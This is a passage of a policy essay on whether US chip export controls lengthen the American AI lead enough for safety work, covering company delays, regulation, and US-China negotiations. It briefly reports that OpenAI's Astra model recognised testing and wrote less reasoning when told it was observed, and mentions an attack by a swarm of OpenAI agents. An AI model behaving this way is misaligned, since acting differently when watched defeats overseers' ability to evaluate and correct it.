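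Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them. The ranking of the plans is still useful because it depends as much on the will to make AI safe as on the time available. A company that ignores safety when it is two months ahead may also ignore it when it is two years ahead, so a chip restriction can lengthen the lead without getting any developer to adopt a safer plan.

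Plan B benefits most from slowing China, because Washington secures the time and China is the rival it worries about. The current American lead of six to seven months is too short for this plan. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be long enough if the government also made every American company slow down. The AI Futures Project treats such a plan as a fallback. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. American developers should continue, as slowly as they could without losing, only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. Washington would then slow China down to buy time.

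In Plan C, one company holds the lead, which is measured from its nearest rival in any country. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that the American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The nearest rival is therefore usually American, so slowing China does not lengthen the leader's lead of a few months.

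A later version of Plan C allows for a lead of one to 12 months. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes a responsible company whose leaders would make great sacrifices to slow down for several months but would still lean towards going ahead. Even so, the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, and it expects real companies to behave less reasonably. It also describes a case in which American companies would lose little of their lead by slowing down. If they coordinate well with one another but have poor security, and most Chinese progress comes from their leaked models and algorithms, China slows down when they do.

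### How much time safety work takes

Some safety measures take hardly any time. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, looked at that year's most discussed American AI safety bills, which called for the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

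Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would spend $25 million on the same work and $25 billion to $75 billion on training a model such as GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would add more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent overall. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

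If the rules added 2 percent to costs, a ten-fold compute advantage would fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thinks a ten-fold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. By the earlier formula, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the lead is about 11 months, and the extra 2 percent would shorten it by about three days. If the rules were ten times as expensive as Alexander thinks, they would still shorten it by less than a month.

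This estimate is weakest on delay. A laboratory can make up for extra spending with slightly more chips, but a month's wait sets it back a month. Alexander included delay in his 1 percent, which is reasonable for rules that mostly require disclosure, like those California, New York and Illinois now have. But the proposals have grown faster than he expected. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block a model's release. In November he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones.

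The time alignment itself needs is much less certain. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, which would have left researchers little to study. Today's models show the relevant problems, so a month of safety work now may achieve more than a month would have then. This is a reason to save a lead until late in development.

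Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. If he is right, no plausible chip restriction could provide enough time by itself, since even a two-year lead would require an implausibly large compute advantage. A shorter delay could still reduce the risk somewhat.

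Lack of time is not the main obstacle to other safety measures. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risks, gave its highest overall score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but they have not used their existing lead to do so.

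Some safety work also lengthens the lead. Alexander points out that California's law requires companies to report how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that better protection both keeps out Chinese spies and contains a hostile AI. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A developer could do this work without a lead, so it adds little to the case for creating one.

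### What companies have done

Anthropic talks about slowing down more than most of its competitors, so its record is a fairly favourable test of premise 4. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Another of its pledges to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that Anthropic would never have had to keep this pledge, because one rival would always refuse.

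Anthropic's best example of spending a lead on safety is its delayed release of Mythos. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Selected partners got access in April. Four months is a substantial delay, but a company can still use a model in its own research while holding back the release.

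On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt.

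Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, his median estimate is that the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

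In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that a 60-day wait would not give the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The last column below divides each delay by the American lead over China, taken as six and a half months, the middle of ChinaTalk's estimate. The comparison holds only if the delay slows the whole American frontier and China does not slow down too.

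| Measure | Modelled delay | Share of the lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 to 5 weeks | 7 to 19% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 to 5 months | 31 to 77% |

Export controls have probably added two to seven months to the American lead, roughly the length of the longest of these waits. Washington could therefore impose a serious rule of this kind now without giving up the lead, partly because of the controls. What Anthropic has actually done uses much less of the lead, and it slows the American frontier only if no other American company is about to move ahead.

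The first row measures how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, not how much safety work gets done. Anthropic's staff could do six weeks of useful security and alignment work while capabilities slipped by only a few days. The safety work would then cause little delay, but that would also be evidence that the company did not need a long lead to do it.

The blog Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already listed among the risks to investors a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's products came out on schedule, including two new models ten days before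 its shares began trading.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. That is weak evidence about what the delay cost, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

OpenAI's record is mixed too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company briefly paused its biggest training run after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the pause to tighten security and run more tests. Outside testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

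Both companies have given up time for safety, but only days or weeks of progress and at most a few months of sales. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the gaps between companies and between countries are so short, which suggests he would consider a longer delay if the gaps were longer. But the gap between American companies would have to grow too, not only the gap between countries.

### Why American companies do not slow down together

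A company that slows down alone lets its rivals win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Such a rule makes a company's caution depend on its competitors' caution, and most of OpenAI's closest competitors are American.

80,000 Hours expects this pressure to grow as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival had fully automated its research, it might make several months' worth of today's progress in that month, and get faster as it went. A unilateral pause would then set a company back the most at the stage when Amodei thinks extra time is most useful.

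Antitrust law could make it legally risky for American developers to slow down together. It forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay better models could look like such an agreement, even if the developers' only motive were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous work. Companies that agreed to slow down might have to rely on a similar argument.

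Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination that would slow AI down are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wants companies to set common standards voluntarily while they wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend in court than one on how fast to build them, but it does less to slow development.

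Companies would also have to check one another's restraint. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, but according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators get less access in practice, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

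Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees, from every American company at the frontier, signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. It asks for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. Still, the support for it suggests that a law binding every American company would meet less resistance from inside the industry than it would have a few years ago.

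A law would solve both problems because it would bind all the companies without requiring a private agreement among them. It would also bring Plan C closer to Plan B, in which the lead that matters is the one over China. So premise 4 depends more on whether the US government would use a longer lead to regulate than on the character of any one company.

### China as an argument against regulation

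President Trump's statements suggest that a longer lead over China would not make Washington more willing to regulate AI, even if fear of China is what stops it now. In September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead of China, but he opposed slowing down because the country could not risk losing its lead, adding that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari). By this reasoning, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down for safety, which is the difficulty Qian met in Washington.

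Some opponents of regulation don't seem to be worried mainly about losing the lead. Astral Codex Ten notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, strongly opposed safety rules but worked to loosen controls on chip exports. The Institute for Progress calculated that one proposal to sell China advanced chips would have cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about two-fold, from between 10- and 30-fold. If the advantage in total compute also fell from ten-fold to two-fold, the lead would shorten by about seven and a half months, compared with about three days for the safety rules. Someone who accepts the larger loss but opposes the safety rules probably has other reasons for opposing regulation, such as its effect on business, and a longer lead would not remove them.

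Supporters of regulation can also cite the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers the objection about China partly by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Zvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. But Amodei also argues against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must be stopped from building AI first, so even in his argument the lead supports only a limited slowdown.

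The Institute for Progress is similarly cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the lead over China to allow more time for managing risks, but they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs. They would slow down only if automated AI research passed a threshold at which it was likely to pose severe risks, and then by encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. A lead can be worth having as an option, but its value then depends on how likely someone is to use it.

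American state legislatures passed disclosure laws despite the argument about China, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged the whole industry to adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators. None of these steps limits the speed of AI development. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering what he called an early outline of possible federal legislation.

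There may also be little time left to pass such a law. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. If both are right, the period when a lead is most valuable could begin before any law is in force, and American companies would use the lead as they do now.

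### Whether an American leader would be safer

Premise 4 compares an American developer with a long lead to the same developer with a short one, so it does not depend on how careful Chinese developers are. Chinese safety practice matters for the other argument supporters of the restrictions made in 2022, in which the world is safer because the more careful side builds AGI first.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests and American reference models with 8 percent. R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and is now an old model. An assessment from April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons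 far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic competes with both companies and chose which results to cite, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as CAISI's.

These tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model. They are much weaker evidence of whether its developer could keep control of a far more capable one. A company can train a model to refuse requests for weapons and still not know whether the model is hiding its goals. Some of the most worrying public evidence on loss of control concerns American models, including the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. American companies have the most capable models, so they would encounter such problems first, and they may also disclose more of them.

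American companies seem to publish more about safety than Chinese ones. Anthropic writes that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The new state laws in the United States require some disclosure, but its quality depends on the company. Zvi doubts that a law could stop a determined company from writing an empty risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy.

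Nobody has a good measure of how much safety research each country does. Anthropic says that more Chinese researchers are worrying about the risks, but that their concern has not led to safety practices as good as American ones. Alexander says people in China are also debating whether they can put safety first without losing the race.

#### Open-weight models

Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. If a Chinese laboratory led and kept releasing models this way, a dangerous new capability could reach everyone at once. The practice may be fading, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

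A lead over open-weight models gives people time to prepare, even if American companies never slow down. After Anthropic gave Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is probably the best evidence that somebody would use extra months for safety. Such repairs have to happen before an open-weight model can find the same flaws, so the lead over China matters even when the leader's nearest competitor is American, as long as that competitor keeps its weights private. The extra time helps most against misuse and does little to stop a leading American company from losing control of its own system.

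#### Which government could regulate better

During the 2022 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant wrote that China more or less did not care about existential risk from AI. Another asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American one, and asked whether Washington was really better able to make and enforce rules for AI companies.

The first participant called this a fair point and said the answer was unclear. The participant relied mainly on the examples of OpenAI and DeepMind (based in London but owned by Google), which openly worried about existential risk and had invested in safety. The participant also thought American policymakers would be easier to persuade, because most people making the case for AI risk spoke English. One encouraging sign was a bill by Senators Portman and Peters that would have required the government to assess global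 catastrophic risks, but the National Security Commission on AI had left existential risk out of its report. The participant knew of no major Chinese group concerned about existential risk, but thought China had much stronger regulatory skills and would probably be better at controlling compute.

In May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles that called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Published principles and an American bill are both weak evidence of what a government will do.

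The reply's confidence in the companies has proved only partly justified. They still do more testing than their Chinese competitors, but Anthropic has given up its unilateral pause commitments and OpenAI released Astra without its testers' assurance. The prediction about policymakers has been more accurate for the states than for the White House, where the president opposes slowing down.

China's national Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require many services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules deal largely with content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics could still be dangerous in other ways. But they give the Chinese government experience in making companies submit models for approval, experience that the US government would need if it wanted to hold American developers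 back. Neither government has yet used such powers to slow AGI development.

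## Whether restrictions harden the race or block an agreement

Premise 5 is that the side effects of restricting China's compute do not cancel the gain. So far the restrictions have lengthened the American lead by perhaps two to seven months, and American companies have used little of that time for safety work, so even modest side effects could outweigh the gain. The restrictions might make China more determined to race, make an agreement harder to reach, use up bargaining power that Washington will want later, or raise the risk of war.

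### How Beijing has reacted

If Washington is willing to give up billions of dollars in sales to keep AI technology out of China, Chinese leaders might conclude that AI decides national power. In the formal models, this would count as higher enmity, which can undo the benefit of a wider gap.

China's official statements are hostile. The day after the US Commerce Department issued its November 2026 rule on rented chips, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In June the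 ministry had made similar complaints about an earlier move to close loopholes, but did not threaten countermeasures (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* also said the rule would not curb the country's steady progress in AI. One, Chen Hong of East China Normal University, blamed it on domestic political pressure and power struggles between US departments. State media have reasons to call the controls both unjust and useless, so this commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But neither the officials nor the experts mentioned the danger of an AGI race. They described the controls as an attack on Chinese industry, and Beijing seems unlikely to believe that Washington is concerned about safety.

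Spending is better evidence of whether restrictions harden the race. China's national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, the only one after the October 2022 rules, was the largest and had the biggest increase over the round before it. But the fund was already eight years old when the rules came out, and *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) also describes a decade of heavy Chinese investment in an independent chip supply. The 2019 round may have been partly a reaction to earlier American pressure, since the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019.

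The belief that AI matters for national power also predates the controls. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes the AI+ Initiative's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition", and China's 2017 national AI plan contained almost the same phrase.

After four years of controls, Beijing still puts AI adoption first and speaks only of "exploring" AGI. The controls have probably done more to strengthen China's existing drive to make its own chips than to create a drive for AGI. Chinese leaders might react more strongly to a restriction imposed now, after Mythos, than they did in 2022, when few governments took AGI seriously.

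### When restricting a rival looks like racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They define a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to get AGI sooner than others. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Supporters of the AGI rationale want to slow competitors so that American developers can slow down too without falling behind. But because Beijing can see the chip rules and not what Washington intends to do with the lead, the policy looks like racing unless American developers visibly slow down.

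The dangers of a race, in their account, include misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, institutions breaking down under rapid change, and people gradually handing over power to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these. Laws and treaties might reduce the others, but they take time however fast AI improves. Speed also hurts safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

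They also doubt that the winner would dominate the losers. A slightly better AI might not be enough to dominate, and a rival could stop the winner's lead from growing by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

They sum up the argument in payoff tables for two countries. The last column below is calculated from their numbers, which they intend only as a ranking of outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | When racing pays |
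|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Always |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Doubt that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If there is any chance the other races |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If that chance is above two-thirds |

The last row matters most. Accounting for the dangers and doubting the value of the prize do not make it safe to hold back, because a country that holds back alone still gets nothing. Holding back becomes a good bet only if cooperation brings large gains and the other side is reasonably likely to cooperate.

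A chip restriction could push China toward racing or toward holding back. If it raised Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is racing from 50 to 75 percent, racing would become China's better option. But a restriction also makes China more likely to lose a race. If that reduced China's payoff when both countries race, from 1 to 0.5, racing would be the better option only if Beijing's estimate were above 80 percent, so at 75 percent China would still do better to hold back.

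Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no country is certain to race. In 2025 they denied that a race was under way, noting that governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. The last point is weaker now that Chinese laboratories seem to be withholding the weights of their best models.

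### Whether China would accept second place

In a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position in AI, as the United States would be in its place. If so, the likely outcomes are a continuing race, perhaps with a few rules, or a deal that sets the same limits for both countries. The participant noted that China was behind in nearly everything in 1990 and now leads in many technologies, so its leaders have good reason to think they can catch up. China's leaders also teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward.

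A deal that sets an equal ceiling requires the leader to stop while the follower catches up. The participant concluded that export controls make such a deal less likely because they antagonise Beijing and, if they work, increase the lead Washington would have to give up.

The participant suggested that this might be why the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviets had roughly caught up. The history partly supports this. In 1963, when the United States had about 28,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 4,000, the two countries agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both could still test underground and build as many weapons as they liked. They first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when neither was far ahead. So a large gap did not prevent a useful agreement, but it may have prevented one that limited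 the number of weapons.

At least one great power has accepted second place in an arms treaty. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had, partly because it could not afford an unlimited building race. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew. An unequal AI agreement that lasted 14 years would still leave a lot of time for safety research. But inspectors can count battleships far more easily than they can measure what an AI system can do.

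In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out that a country's own nuclear bombs are very unlikely to go off by accident, whereas its own AI might well turn on it. The leading country therefore gains more by stopping than it would have in a nuclear race, even if it gives up its lead. This weakens the forum argument, but only if American leaders believe the danger is real.

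Others in the forum debate doubted that softening the controls would help. One replied that easing them unilaterally would hardly change the chance of an agreement, while keeping them would help if, as was more likely, none was reached. Later events give this argument some support. The United States agreed to license H200 sales in December 2025, and China responded by limiting imports. The United States tightened the rules in November 2026, and the two presidents still discussed AI three days later. Neither change seems to have affected the talks much, although they have not yet covered a pause.

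#### Bargaining from a large lead

Anthropic claims that safety talks with China would go best if the American lead were large. The best argument for this is that the side falling behind has more to gain from stopping the race. There is little evidence yet that a large lead helps talks in practice. The two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, when the October 2022 rules had been in force for a year and a half. An opinion article in Townhall says those talks produced nothing because there was no leverage. It says there is leverage now, but attributes this to the speed of AI development, not to chips. Chinese officials the writer met complained about export controls, but many accepted that the two countries face a common threat.

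A larger lead also makes the leader less willing to stop, a problem Friedman describes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Beijing would be drawn to a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, but Washington would probably reject it. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. American reluctance now seems the greater obstacle, since the president opposes slowing down.

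#### Chips and enforcement

Control over chips could also make a pause easier to enforce. If both governments know where all the large stocks of chips are, neither has to take the other's word. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls such a deal "trustless", because neither side could cheat. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and equipment to verify how that compute is used would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

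This is an argument for tracking chips, which is different from refusing to sell them. An embargo gives buyers a reason to hide their chips, and inspectors would have to find those already smuggled into China. But an embargo also keeps the total number of chips small, and Kokotajlo thinks a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. Tracking would also have to cover Huawei's factories, which requires Beijing's cooperation whatever Washington does about exports.

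### The AI Futures Project's plan for a deal

The most detailed proposal for a US-China agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. It is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, not a forecast. The two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to work on alignment. Kokotajlo describes the terms in his interview with 80,000 Hours:

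- Both countries ban rapid AI progress driven by automated research.
- Developers publish what happens in their frontier training centres, including their methods, while customers' use of AI stays private.
- Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so nobody builds an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal collapses, both sides lose the data centres they built under it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's, or each might build in a third country where its rival could destroy them without starting a war.

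The last term deals with the chips that keep accumulating while a pause slows research. If the agreement broke down after several years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute.

In the scenario, the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to widen it. China signs the deal because it expects to lose its power otherwise. Under the plan, the United States uses its lead to get China to sign, then gives up that lead. Someone could therefore support export controls before such a deal and want to drop them afterwards. Kokotajlo's list of interim steps includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", which allows either option but not the current, poorly enforced controls.

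He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the United States could start regulating without a long lead over China, and doing so would give China better evidence of American intentions than any statement.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, questions whether China would feel such pressure. China makes more electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity than the United States, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI threatens that lead. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents shout and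 threaten until Xi gives in. Governments might hesitate to let a rival destroy their data centres without first knowing how they would settle disputes. The country whose economy relied less on AI might even gain by destroying both sides' chips.

Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even a deal without one would be better than the present situation. He conceded that China would have less reason to sign a deal if it caught up or did not see the danger in a gap of a few months. But if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates that the plan would still carry about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. These are personal judgements by people who support the plan.

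A restriction that makes a deal less likely therefore does less harm than it might seem. If the chance of a deal is 10 percent and new controls cut it by a fifth, it falls by two percentage points. That could still matter greatly if a deal is the only way to leave enough time for alignment.

### Where the talks stand

Unofficial contacts have survived the controls. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Official progress has been slower. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott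 Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

The two presidents agreed on a name and timetable for the dialogue in Washington in September. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In a speech in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

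The chip rule came out on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

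The new restriction did not stop the talks, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that Beijing will not discuss AI safety while Washington withholds chips. It is weaker evidence about whether restrictions would block a pause, because neither president is asking for one. Before the September summit Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

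A channel for communicating about incidents and shared testing methods could still reduce the danger of a race, and neither requires the two countries to be equal. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which is more modest than a treaty. The restrictions seem to harm this kind of cooperation less than they might harm an agreement on how fast either country may develop AI.

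### Leverage that runs out

Washington can threaten to cut off chips only while China is still getting them. Once a restriction is in force, Washington can instead offer to lift it, and that offer is worth more the more China needs the chips. China needs them now, but the offer will lose value as Chinese chip factories expand. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it already values the offer less than its compute shortage would imply.

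In 2026 Washington was not trying to exchange chips for safety commitments. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the most advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said they had not been part of the September talks (ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*). Some on the Chinese side also prefer to discuss the two subjects separately. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. The objection therefore holds only if a later US government would be willing to trade chips for safety commitments, because otherwise Washington loses no bargaining power over safety by restricting chips now.

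A restriction also gives more leverage if the other side knows what would end it. In the forum debate, the participant who opposed the controls proposed that Washington first offer China an international framework and restrict chips only if China refused, much as governments tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. The November rule had no such condition. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chen, in Shanghai, also thought American domestic politics was behind it. If Beijing shares that view, it has little reason to expect the controls to be lifted in return for restraint on AI.

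Chip rentals could be the most useful means of enforcing an agreement. A Chinese laboratory that has bought chips can keep running them for years after a cutoff, but one that rents them in Malaysia can lose access immediately. Washington could allow rentals while China complied with a deal and stop them if it cheated. The November rule requires a licence for rentals but does not ban them, so a future government could use it this way, though refusing every licence would leave no access to withdraw.

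China has bargaining power too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue in China than in the United States. Beijing can also restrict exports, as it did with rare-earth metals in 2025. The commerce ministry made its threat of countermeasures during a trade truce that the two governments had just extended by two months, so each new chip rule may harm US interests outside AI.

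### Sabotage and preventive attack

An American lead large enough to make American developers feel safe might make Chinese leaders feel that their country is in immediate danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that neither superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. If one side seemed close to superintelligence, the other would have reason to fear for its survival, because the leading side might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else.

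"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that a state threatened by a rival's AI project would begin with espionage. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally strike the building with missiles. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could be stable because each side would hold back, expecting the other to disable its project. To keep a standoff from turning into a war, the paper recommends agreeing in advance on what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

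If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a very long lead may be impossible to keep, because China would act before the lead grew too large. They do not say how many months would be too many. The months that the controls have added so far are probably too few to make China act, but a two-year lead, the top of Anthropic's target range, might be enough. The danger would also grow as AI research sped up, because each month of lead would matter more.

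Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless favour stronger export controls, chiefly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. They also want officials to catch chips smuggled to China. They object to seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, but a country can restrict chips without seeking one.

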